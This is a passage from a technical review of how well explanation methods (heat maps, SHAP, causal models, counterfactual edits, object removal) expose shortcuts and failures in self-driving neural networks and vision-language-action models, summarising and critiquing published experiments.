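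An odd explanation is hard to interpret when nobody knows whether the model is flawed. If the heat map for the car at the roadworks is bright over the warning sign and dark over the barrier, the model may be relying on the sign, or the model may be fine and the heat map wrong. A sensible heat map is ambiguous too, because a flawed model and a flawed explanation method can together produce a plausible picture. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) set out these combinations in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, and warn that people cannot tell them apart by eye. When researchers plant the flaw themselves, they know what the model does, so only the explanation is in doubt.

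A test with a planted cue works only if the model uses that cue. A network may not learn to use a cue that researchers have added to its training data, so they have to confirm that it does, for instance by removing the cue and running the model again.

### Image classifiers with planted flaws

The best-known tests of this kind come from image classification, and Julius Adebayo led three of them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), he and his colleagues replaced the learned settings of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change drastically when the learning is gone. Maps made from plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a method that makes sharper-looking maps, still produced almost the same maps after the upper layers had been randomised. Its maps looked convincing largely because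 they traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector does.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, examined faults that engineers might meet in practice, including training photographs whose backgrounds correlated with their labels, mislabelled training examples, and networks with some layers reset. The attribution methods could expose a model's reliance on the background, but they did not reliably reveal the wrong labels. People who were shown attributions and asked to judge the models failed to recognise defective ones from the attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

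In the background test, the researchers knew which part of the heat map to check, but an engineer searching for an unknown shortcut does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues to training images, verified that the resulting models relied on them, and then assessed whether explanations would help a user who did not know what the cue was. Attribution methods, concept methods and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a decision were all ineffective for such a user, especially when the cue did not stand out in the image, as with a blurred background. Attribution methods could also indicate that a model relied on the cue when it did not.

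The blurred background matters for driving because many plausible shortcuts also involve changes to the whole image, such as those caused by low sun, a wet road or a slightly dirty lens. A heat map has no single place to mark these changes, and an engineer who sees a diffuse heat map may not think of haze.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for directly comparing different types of explanation. The two findings are compatible if explanations from flawed and sound models differ in ways that a computer can measure but a person overlooks. Both studies, however, compare explanations from models that have the flaw with explanations from models that don't, which an engineer with only one trained driving model cannot do.

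Researchers have since developed a very large number of ways to score explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 relevant publications and sorted the measures in them into 41 groups. Researchers have also begun to run tests with known causes on large driving models by disturbing the camera images, which takes much less computation than retraining a large model with a flaw in its data.

### Seven disturbances in 1,996 driving clips

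Priyadershi and colleagues, the NVIDIA team that called SHAP associational, published one such experiment in June 2026. It illustrates a paper that mainly scores explanation methods against 19 criteria drawn from safety standards. The team took 1,996 clips of real driving and applied seven disturbances at several strengths each: excess brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly blocked sensor. They tested one NVIDIA VLA, which the paper does not name, and recorded the results in a table of 79,840 rows. Each clip has 40 rows, including one for the undisturbed clip. The table lists the active disturbance and its strength, along with features of the scenario and of the planned trajectory.

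The researchers then asked what three types of explanation could recover from these results.

SHAP explained a stand-in model fitted to this table to predict how far a disturbance shifts the trajectory. On clips it had not seen, the model had an R² of 0.119, meaning it accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the trajectory shifts. SHAP could reveal nothing about the rest.

One test applied SHAP to *silent failures*, in which the end of the trajectory moved by more than a metre but the VLA's written reasons stayed the same. SHAP placed the active disturbance among its five highest-ranked features in 52.9% of the matched cases. How good this result is depends on how many features were ranked. A random order would put the right feature in the top five half of the time if there were 10 features, and a quarter of the time if there were 20. The task was also easier than a real investigation,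 because the table had a column for the cause. When a car misjudges a junction at dusk, no column records the darkness and its strength. Across all cases, SHAP ranked a general severity score highest, from which an engineer learns that strong disturbances matter but not which one was present.

The second type of explanation was a structural causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and estimates of how large the effects are. Software learned the arrows from the table. In all ten random divisions of the data, it found that brightness, darkness and noise affected the trajectory. Fog, motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor never appeared in the diagram.

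A direct comparison of the disturbed clips with their clean originals showed that all seven disturbances changed the trajectory, including these four. The learning software omitted these four because it adds an arrow only when the data pass a statistical test, and the threshold was a strict 1%. Fog appeared when the researchers relaxed the threshold to 5%, but the other three were still missing at 10%. Their effects were smaller, and the columns that record them contain zeros in at least 92% of rows, so the test had too little data to detect them. An engineer who relied on the diagram alone would wrongly conclude that rain does not affect this driving model.

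Priyadershi and colleagues also tested whether a learned method could name the disturbance from its downstream effects alone. This test most closely resembles the task of an investigator who sees what the car did and has to work out why. The method was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always naming the most common answer.

The third type was the VLA's written reasons. Each consists of an action, a target and a reason, and the researchers checked whether any of these fields had changed. In the quarter of disturbed cases with the largest trajectory shifts (19,461 cases), at least one field changed 48.4% of the time. In the other 51.6%, the model planned a substantially different path but gave the same account of it, so a passenger or engineer reading only the text would not have noticed the change.

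One silent failure shows how all three explanations can miss the cause. Excess brightness shifted the car's trajectory by 32.37 metres as it approached a stop signal at low speed. The threshold for the largest quarter of shifts was 14.76 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and four of its top five features described the shape of the trajectory, which is a symptom of the failure. The causal model had the disturbance as a recorded label, but the anomaly it had learned to detect pointed to a later quantity in the causal chain, which was also a symptom. The written reasons did not change, but this adds no evidence because the researchers defined silent failures as those in which the reasons stay the same.

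The figure of 32 metres may combine the gaps at many points along two paths, rather than measure how far the slow-moving car ended up from where it should be. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a related study of NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, compares two trajectories by squaring the gap between them at each of 64 points, adding the squares and taking the square root. Two paths that are d metres apart throughout then differ by √(64d²) = 8d. If the clip experiment used the same measure, 32.37 metres corresponds to paths about four metres apart throughout, which is still a serious error at a stop signal.

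The experiment covers one driving model and one collection of clips, with artificial disturbances, and the brightness case is a single example that the researchers chose. Its most useful result may be that running the model on a clip with and without rain, which requires no explanation method, revealed an effect that the fitted causal model missed. This agrees with the advice from attribution theory to test the model directly, although such tests only cover conditions that someone thinks to try.

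### Heat maps as an early warning

An explanation method might warn that something is wrong even if it cannot identify the cause. If heat maps look different shortly before a car leaves the road, software could monitor them and raise an alarm. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a related system, in which a second network predicts the steering error of PilotNet, an early steering network. The second network made better predictions from saliency maps than from the camera images themselves.

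Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a full warning system on this idea and tested it against known failures. They used DAVE-2, an NVIDIA network that converts a camera image directly into a steering angle, in a simple driving simulator. For every image, their tool computes how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the steering angle, and averages this over 20 slightly noisy copies of the image. In normal driving, the resulting map is bright along the two edges of the lane. In their example from the seconds before a failure, some of the brightness has moved to the background.

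The researchers produced failures in two ways. In 51 laps, a network trained in sunshine drove in rain, snow, fog or darkness. In another 20 laps, the weather was good but the network's training was deliberately faulty, for example because it used wrongly labelled data. The car left the track 349 times, and about two thirds of these failures came from the faulty training.

ThirdEye reduces each heat map to one number. One of its two best versions measures how much the map changes from one image to the next. The researchers set the alarm level using only normal driving, so that about 5% of short time windows in sunny conditions would exceed it. ThirdEye then warned of 99% of the failures, averaged over windows one, two and three seconds ahead, and of 98% at three seconds. Earlier work in the simulator had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles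 per hour. *Precision*, the share of alarms that were correct, was 44%. SelfOracle, an older tool that examines only the camera images, warned of 86% of the failures with a precision of 31%.

This is good evidence that the maps contain information about coming failures, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the alarm works as long as the map changes at the right time, whatever the map means. The driver or engineer who receives the alarm also learns nothing about the cause. The alarm threshold also allows many false alarms. If 5% of one-second windows in ordinary driving trigger an alarm, the driver gets three false alarms every minute.

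Simpler signals now predict misbehaviour better than ThirdEye does. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reran ThirdEye on the same collection of simulations and compared it with measures of the network's uncertainty. One measure uses an *ensemble*, in which engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points and measure how much the steering angles disagree. Another, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its output varies.

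| Warning signal | Failures predicted | Precision | Failures predicted 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (changes in the heat map) | 88% | 24% | 82% |
| SelfOracle (unfamiliar camera images) | 79% | 60% | 64% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 84% |

The table gives averages over three sets of failures. ThirdEye did clearly worse than in its original test, and it now ranked below SelfOracle on a combined score that gives more weight to missed failures than to false alarms. Grewal and colleagues counted 265 failures and calculated the time windows from each recording's frame rate, whereas the earlier study used a fixed number of images. This may explain part of the drop. ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles because it has to compute a heat map for every image.

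Stocco and Tonella worked on both studies, so the comparison is not an independent replication. It also reports each method at the alarm level that worked best for it on these failures, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. But the gap in precision between ThirdEye and even a small ensemble is wide, and the researchers had no obvious reason to make their own earlier tool look bad.

Even the best of these alarms would be hard to use on a road. The threshold chosen for the ensembles allows false alarms in about 0.1% of windows, or 3.6 per hour if each window lasts one second. In the simulator, the car failed several times per lap on average, so most alarms were correct. If a car failed once in 1,000 hours, the same threshold would produce about 3,600 false alarms for every failure.

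A change in a VLA's written reasons is another possible signal. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested this on 1,996 driving scenarios under eight disturbances. In the summed measure described above, the trajectory shifted by an average of 4.1 metres when the text stayed exactly the same and 21.8 metres when any word changed. They counted a shift of more than 5 metres as unsafe, a total that two paths would reach if they were only about 0.6 metres apart throughout. The text changed in 65% of the unsafe cases and 10% of the others.

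The signal worked best when the disturbance was mild. With faint noise it caught 79% of the large shifts, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. With the heaviest noise it caught 63%, and false alarms rose to 27%. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that under heavy noise the language part of the model reverts to likely-sounding phrases while the trajectory goes wrong. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between changed text and trajectory shifts, but this was calculated from averages for the eight disturbances. For individual cases, which a warning system has to judge, the correlation was 0.53.

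A more basic obstacle is that the alarm compares the text for a disturbed image with the text for a clean copy of the same image, and a car in fog has no clean copy. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing the text from one moment to the next instead, but they have not yet tested this. The model was also slow in their set-up, taking 8 to 15 seconds per case to plan a trajectory that lasts 6.4 seconds.

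### Sorting failures by cause

Engineers can also use heat maps after a test, which may leave them with thousands of images that a network got wrong, too many to examine one at a time. If the network got images with similar heat maps wrong for similar reasons, software could group the images by heat map, and an engineer could look at a few from each group.

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into a tool named HUDD. It starts from the network's wrong output and distributes responsibility for it backwards through the layers, producing heat maps of both the image and the network's internal units. It then measures the distance between every pair of heat maps and repeatedly merges the most similar images into groups. An engineer who looks at five images per group inspects between 1.5%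 and 23% of the failed images, depending on the network.

Fahmy and colleagues checked whether the groups correspond to causes by using simulated images, for which they knew settings such as the angle of the head. They listed in advance the values likely to cause trouble, such as a gaze direction on the border between two categories. A group counted as explained if one of these settings varied much less within the group than across all the failures, and if its average within the group was close to a troublesome value. 13 of 15 groups met this test for a network that detects where a driver is looking, 8 of 14 for one that detects closed eyes, and 15 of 17 for one that detects the position of the head. All three networks analyse images of the driver, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a network that plans a path.

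Sorting was also meant to help choose new images for retraining, but the benefit was small. For a network that recognises traffic signs, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 93.0% with images HUDD selected, and to 92.7% with the same number of randomly selected images. Most of the improvement came from having more training images.

As with the alarms, a method without heat maps did better in a later comparison. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) groups failed images by appearance, using features from a general image-recognition network. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, tested 99 combinations of techniques on six networks, one of which predicts steering angles from road images. They planted the causes of failure themselves, taking images that a network had handled correctly and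 altering them with noise, blur, darkness, a wrong scale or, for some of the networks inside the car, an object such as a face mask, until the network failed.

A perfect method would put only images with the same planted cause in each group. The typical combination that used features from general image-recognition networks produced groups in which 80% of the images shared a cause, compared with 65% for combinations that used heat maps or a related compression technique. The best combination averaged 95% and reached almost 100% for the steering network.

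According to Attaoui and colleagues, heat maps did poorly because they mark the pixels that influenced the output, while blur or darkness affects every pixel. Two blurred images may therefore have quite different heat maps and end up in different groups. The blurred backgrounds in the image-classifier tests posed a similar problem. All four causes planted for the steering network affected the whole image, so the test does not show how heat maps would perform if the cause were a single object, such as a warning sign. They might do better in that case.

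In a further test, the best-performing combination found every cause that accounted for a large share of the failed images, but only 85% of the less common causes, which engineers are most likely to have missed already.

### Flaws that nobody planted

A method's success rate on planted flaws may differ from its success rate on real ones. Suppose that a method finds 80 of 100 planted shortcuts, and that engineers who use it also discover eight shortcuts that nobody planted. If real shortcuts are as easy to find as planted ones, those eight are about 80% of the total, and about two remain. Software engineers call this kind of estimate error seeding. But if the method finds only 20% of real shortcuts, which a test on planted ones cannot rule out, there were about 40 to begin with and about 32 remain.

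Real flaws are probably harder to identify than planted ones. Researchers choose cues that they can describe and insert, and they make them strong enough to affect the model. Attaoui and colleagues gave each altered image one known cause of failure, whereas in natural failures the direction and strength of the light and the position of a head may combine. They write that they could not accurately assess their methods on natural failures, because the causes are hard to determine and people might disagree about them. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also warns that results from current tests might not transfer to real situations.

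Attaoui and colleagues adapted some of the image-recognition networks to the task by training them further on ordinary images from the same source, without the planted faults. This made the groups much less pure. The adapted networks had apparently lost features that would have helped to recognise faults the training had not prepared them for, and sorted the images by familiar differences instead.

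A test with known answers can also count a discovery as a miss. In the HUDD study, two groups of head images did not match any cause on the researchers' list. Fahmy and colleagues looked at them and saw faces with visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images and may have confused the network. The two groups were arguably the most useful ones, but the scoring rule counted both as misses because nobody had thought of teeth beforehand.

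HUDD could find the teeth only because the network had already made mistakes on those images. A shortcut that produces correct driving leaves no failures to sort and nothing to set off an alarm. Nobody had planted PlanT 2.0's dependence on traffic cones, and Gerstenecker and colleagues found it only by removing the cones.

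## Experiments that change the scene and watch the driving

The kind of experiment that exposed PlanT 2.0's dependence on cones works for any driving model that engineers can run. For the car at the roadworks, an engineer who suspects the warning sign would:

1. choose the sign as the cue to test;
2. remove it from the input and fill the gap with plausible background;
3. run the model again with everything else unchanged, including any random numbers it uses;
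4. measure how far the trajectory moved;
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 with a *control edit*, for example on an equally large patch of empty verge.

A common measure for step 4 is the average distance between the two paths. If pₜ is the planned position at moment t in the original scene, p′ₜ the planned position in the edited scene and T the number of points, then

shift = (1/T) × sum over t of ‖p′ₜ − pₜ‖.

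If removing the sign shifts the path by 1.5 metres and the control edit shifts it by 0.1 metres, the model depends on the sign in this scene. If both edits shift it by 1.5 metres, the model is probably reacting to traces of the editing. The experiment alone can't show whether dependence on the sign is a flaw, because that requires knowing how the car should drive. Here it would be a flaw, because the barrier still blocks the lane and the car has to move left with or without the sign.

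### A check on an early steering network

The driving networks that researchers tested before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiments on them established the method and exposed several of its pitfalls.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers …*, tested their own heat maps of PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network. The maps were bright over lane markings, the lower edges of cars and the grass at the roadside. They separated these bright regions, plus a 30-pixel margin, from the rest of each image. They then moved one part sideways, kept the other in place and recorded how the steering changed.

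Across 200 images, moving the regions that were bright in the maps changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole picture. Moving only the background, as a control, had a much smaller effect. The maps had therefore highlighted the regions that mattered most for steering, at least in the typical image. These results are median changes, which can hide a minority of images in which the background mainly determined the steering.

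The test shows where the important pixels are, but not how the network interprets them. Bojarski and colleagues were pleased that PilotNet had learned to use bushes along the edge of the road, a cue that engineers might not have thought of. That cue could be a shortcut that fails where the bushes don't follow the kerb. The explanation came first and the intervention supported it, but neither was meant to find flaws.

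### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain how a network that imitates a driver can mistake an effect of braking for its cause. In their example, the camera image includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. (This is the car's own indicator, not the brake lights of a car ahead.)

Some invented numbers show how strongly training can favour the rule "brake if the indicator is on". Suppose that the recording has ten images per second, that the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and that the indicator follows the brake with a delay of one image. The rule is then wrong in only two of each minute's 600 images, those in which the driver starts or stops braking. It agrees with the human 99.7% of the time and gets the same score when tested on other recordings.

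On the road, the network itself controls the brake. When a pedestrian steps out, the indicator is off, so the network does not brake and the indicator stays off. The rule was rarely wrong, but it failed at the moment when braking has to begin.

This kind of failure is called *causal confusion*. In Pearl's notation, P(brake | indicator on) is close to 1 in the recordings. But switching on the indicator by hand would give a human driver no reason to brake, so P(brake | do(indicator on)) is no higher than usual. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the road hazard as a hidden common cause, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. If a scene has n cues, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes, and recordings alone generally can't identify the right one. De Haan and colleagues therefore train one network that can drive with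 any subset of the cues, then find the best subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also cite results from networks that Wang and colleagues trained to drive in a realistic video game. A version that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but it did worse on all three measures. The researchers found the problem without help from an explanation method, by removing the past positions entirely and letting the network drive.

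Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes them to covariate shift, in which the model's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in the recordings. The paper describes the problem as unsolved under either diagnosis. One well-known case is the inertia problem, in which a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Each known case has needed either its own remedy or a labour-intensive general one, in which an expert keeps correcting the model as it acts.

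### Testing what heat maps seem to show

People often use heat maps to make claims about what a network has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims from 11 papers on networks that play video games. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. The researchers then tested three claims of this kind, using versions of the games in which they could move any object.

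In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Heat maps are often bright over a gap in the wall, which suggests that the network has learned to aim for gaps. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the gap sideways and mirroring the scene. If the network had learned to aim for gaps, the bright area should have moved with the gap, but its brightness depended heavily on the gap's position.

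In Amidar, a maze game, enemies near the player seemed to light up more than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 images showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their brightness, so observers had mostly read the pattern into the images.

In the remaining test, the most interesting one for shortcuts, the heat maps of Amidar were bright over the displayed score, which a player does not need to move through the maze. When the researchers changed the displayed number, the network played worse, so it did depend on the score. But some changes hurt its play more than others, while the brightness of the score stayed much the same. An engineer could have learned from the heat map that the score was worth testing, but not how much changing it could harm the network's play.

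### Deleting road users who should not matter

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) applied object removal to traffic on a large scale. They used forecasting models, which predict the path of Waymo's recording car from a map and a list of nearby road users. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user who might influence the driver. The researchers treated road users as relevant if at least one person had marked them, and on average only 13% met that standard.

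The researchers then deleted all the others, which should have left the correct path unchanged. Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. For the MultiPath++ model, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. This small rise understates the effect, because the error fell in 43% of scenes, which offset much of the increase in others. The average size of the change, whether up or down, was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original average error. Across all the models tested, this percentage was between 25% and 38%. In most scenes the error changed little, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight.

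The average change over all models was 0.145 metres when the researchers deleted the relevant road users and 0.131 metres when they deleted the irrelevant ones. Since there are far more irrelevant road users, the researchers also ran a control in which they deleted only as many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones in the scene, and the average change fell to 0.051 metres. The models did distinguish between the two groups, but the small, unjustified influences of many irrelevant road users added up.

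Some of the change may have been justified. In a queue of five cars, the researchers expected people to mark only the car directly in front, although a driver might sensibly watch the others too. But mislabelling doesn't easily explain the worst cases, in some of which the predicted path broke the rules of the road once parked cars were removed. This suggests that the model had used the parked cars rather than its map to work out where it could drive.

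The researchers found these dependences with human labels and deletions, without help from an explanation method, and looked for reasons afterwards. The deletions also suggested a partial remedy, which was to remove stationary road users at random during training. This reduced one model's average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also lowered its ordinary error.

### Blanking the cameras

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took object removal to its limit by removing everything the cameras see from the input to VAD, an end-to-end model that also receives the car's own speed and motion. The earlier finding that open-loop scores on nuScenes barely depend on perception comes from this experiment.

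| Change to the input | Average distance from the recorded path | Collision rate | Rate of hitting the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Reported speed set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% |

Without images, VAD detected no objects, yet its planned path was on average only nine centimetres further from the human driver's than it was with them. This is possible because about 74% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. Li and colleagues conclude that the car's own motion dominates the plan. But the collision rate also rose by more than 60% and the rate of hitting the kerb by half, so the cameras contributed something that the average distance doesn't show.

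The speed edits are weaker evidence of a flaw than the blank images. A car should plan a different path when it is standing still than when it is moving, so a large response to a change in speed is partly correct. But no competent driver would carry on as before after losing sight of the road.

Here too, the intervention came first, and Li and colleagues later looked at the internal activity of a simple planner they had built. In the version that received the car's speed, the activity was concentrated around the car and often behind it, while in the version without speed it lay mostly ahead. This pattern fits the same account, but it would have been hard to interpret without the experiment.

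### Letting a computer find the edit

In all these experiments, a person decided what to change. A computer can instead search for a small change to the image that produces the opposite decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* presents this method as a development of earlier work, in which deleting an object could switch a decision from "stop" to "go".

A direct search through the pixels usually fails. It finds faint noise that flips the network's decision but looks like nothing to a person. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, avoid this by searching through the settings of an image generator. The method first divides a street image into categories such as road, car, building and traffic light, and describes the appearance of each category by a list of numbers. If z stands for all these numbers, z₀ for their original values, G(z) for the image that the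 generator draws from them and M for the network under study, the computer looks for the z that minimises

penalty if M(G(z)) is not the target decision + λ × ‖z − z₀‖².

The second term keeps the new image close to the old one, and λ sets how strongly. Because the generator produces only street scenes, the change is usually something a person can see. The layout stays fixed, so the generator can turn a traffic light green but cannot move a car.

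Jacob and colleagues tested a network that classifies single images as "move forward" or "stop". Many of the changes that flipped its decision were reassuring, such as traffic lights changing colour or brake lights going out. But in one scene, turning the traffic light green was enough to produce "move forward" even though a stopped car still blocked the way. When the researchers allowed changes only to buildings, green or red gleams on the facades could flip the decision. The supplement to *STEEX* also notes slight changes to road texture, which may point to another shortcut.

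The search shows that a coloured reflection on a wall can change the network's decision, which a person choosing objects to delete would be unlikely to test. It doesn't show how often the network relies on such reflections in ordinary streets.

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the restriction on layout. Its generator represents a scene as up to 40 "blobs", each with a position, size, shape, angle and appearance, so the search can bring a parked car closer or add a vehicle. The search favours changing as few blobs as possible. In one scene, the network did not choose "stop" although the car in front seemed to be braking. It would have chosen "stop" if another vehicle had also had its brake lights on, a result the researchers call unexpected and worth investigating.

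They also tested whether counterfactual images help people understand a network. They trained a network to judge whether the car could turn right and gave it a deliberate flaw: cars on the left could affect its answer. Of 20 people who saw counterfactual images, 65% mentioned the left side when they described the network. None of the 20 people in a control group did. The first group also predicted the network's answers to new images more accurately, getting 70% right against 52.5%. Counterfactual images did better here than attribution methods did in Adebayo's tests with unknown cues, but the groups were small, the flaw was planted, and anyone who used the word "left" counted as having found it.

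This approach is limited by the image generator it uses. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tried a general-purpose generator on a similar stop-or-go task. The generator's edits flipped 82% of the decisions but changed most of the image, so it is difficult to tell which changes mattered. All these networks also classify single images, a much simpler task than planning a path.

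### Removing objects from the view of a modern model

*What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, July 2026) applied object removal to Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA VLA, using a method called Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. From each of 210 nuScenes scenes, the researchers chose the front-camera image with the most objects. Software outlined the objects, and a Google image generator removed them one at a time and filled in the background, producing about 3,000 edited images. Because Alpamayo 1 generates several random trajectories for each image, the researchers averaged them before measuring how much each removal shifted the trajectory. They repeated everything with three sets of random numbers.

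| Object removed | Number of objects | Average shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 3.93 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 2.04 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 3.55 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 4.53 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 5.28 m |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 1.89 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 7.78 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m | 1.90 m |

Some of these results make sense. Traffic lights have a large effect for their size. Software could identify the colour of 119 lights, and among these, removing a red one shifted the path by 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. Other results look like shortcuts. Fire hydrants rank above people, although there were only 17 hydrants. In one scene, a pedestrian who had already crossed had more influence than one stepping into the car's path, and in another, the most influential object was a tennis racket.

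An engineer would want to know, before treating the tennis racket as a flaw, how much the path moves when nothing relevant has changed. Panda and colleagues report no control edit that would measure this, and there are signs that random variation is large. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene across the three runs, and only 40% of the top three stayed in the top three. Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human's in 49.3% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but noise would produce the same result. They conclude that the rankings of individual objects are unreliable but the averages for types of object are reliable, which seems right for types with hundreds of examples.

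Object size raises the same difficulty, because large objects may matter more to the model or large edits may disturb it more. The most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the next one 13,932. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) removed objects from everyday photographs and found that vision-language models give more weight to size than people do, so large objects could really matter more to the driving model. Editing equally large patches of empty road could separate the two explanations. Panda and colleagues also blanked the other cameras and supplied a single still image, so the model may react differently with its usual inputs.

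The study then measured how the edits changed the internal activity in each layer of Alpamayo 1, which has an image encoder, a language model and a component that generates the trajectory. For each layer, the researchers calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activity vectors for the original and edited images. The result is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction.

In the language model, the difference stayed flat until about layer 15 of 36. It then grew to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks but stayed near zero for cars. At the handover to the trajectory component, the median difference was only 0.0002. The trajectory component then amplified the difference in every case, typically by a factor of 47 to 106. A monitor placed at the handover would therefore have to detect very small changes.

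Measuring changes at the handover might still miss some changes in the output. Panda and colleagues split the edits at the median into large and small changes at the handover, then split them the same way by change in the output's accuracy. The two splits agreed for 66% of edits, compared with 50% expected by chance. For 17%, the output changed noticeably although the handover hardly did, which they attribute to a route that bypasses the handover point. Noise could also explain part of this.

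Their figures for the image encoder are probably meaningless. The differences were negative and around 10⁻⁷, which the researchers interpret as greater uniformity in the filled-in region. But 1 minus a cosine similarity cannot be negative, and 10⁻⁷ is about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. They acknowledge that their layer comparisons show what changes but not why. Other researchers remove objects to test a VLA's written reasons, and edit images to check its internal features.

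### Traces of the editing

An edit can change more than the engineer intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. Deleting a truck, for example, also uncovers the road behind it, and may leave the truck's shadow on the ground.

Wen and colleagues had 14 people check that the target objects were gone, and excluded any object that covered more than 30% of the image. Such checks are useful but not enough, because a network can respond to patterns people can't see, such as the faint noise that STEEX has to avoid. A control edit tests whether the network is responding to traces of the editing. Models that receive a list of objects avoid this problem, since an engineer can delete an entry without leaving a trace. A simulator also avoids it by redrawing the scene without the object.

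Even a perfect edit may produce an unusual scene. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that their models may have struggled with the deletions partly because nearly empty streets were rare in the training data. The failure still matters, because cars will meet empty streets, but a model that has never learned to drive on an empty street needs different training from one that steers by parked cars.

### Combinations of objects

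Removing one object at a time can miss a dependence completely. The model EITHER brakes for a pedestrian or for brake lights ahead. In a scene with both, it still brakes if an engineer removes only one, so both cues get a score of zero. Shapley values do better, giving each cue 1/2, because they also consider the scene without either cue. Roelofs and colleagues give a similar example of two pedestrians who both block the car's way.

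Most scenes have too many combinations of objects to test them all. Panda and colleagues' scenes contain 14 objects on average, which means 14 single removals, 91 pairs and 16,384 groups of any size. An engineer could instead start by deleting everything that should not matter, as in *Causal Agents*. If the path changes, the engineer splits the deleted group in half and tests each half, repeating this until the cause is found. This method takes few runs, but it can miss two influences that cancel each other out.

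### From a shifted path to a crash

The experiments on forecasting models, VAD and Alpamayo 1 were all open-loop, so no car drove the planned paths. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes how the collision rate is usually calculated. Software places a box at each point of the planned path and checks whether the box overlaps with a recorded road user.

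A shift of half a metre may be harmless. The car may only brake slightly later, and the next plan, a fraction of a second afterwards, may correct it. The shift could also be the start of a growing error. Even a much smaller shift can accompany a serious failure. Blanking VAD's cameras moved its path only nine centimetres further from the human driver's, but a car that drove blind would soon hit something.

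Closed-loop experiments remove this uncertainty by showing what a changed trajectory leads to, but they rely on a simulator. PlanT 2.0's failure without the cones, for example, was observed rather than inferred from its planned path. It would be efficient to screen many edits open-loop, then run closed-loop tests on those that shift the path most and a random sample of the rest.

### What a changed scene can prove

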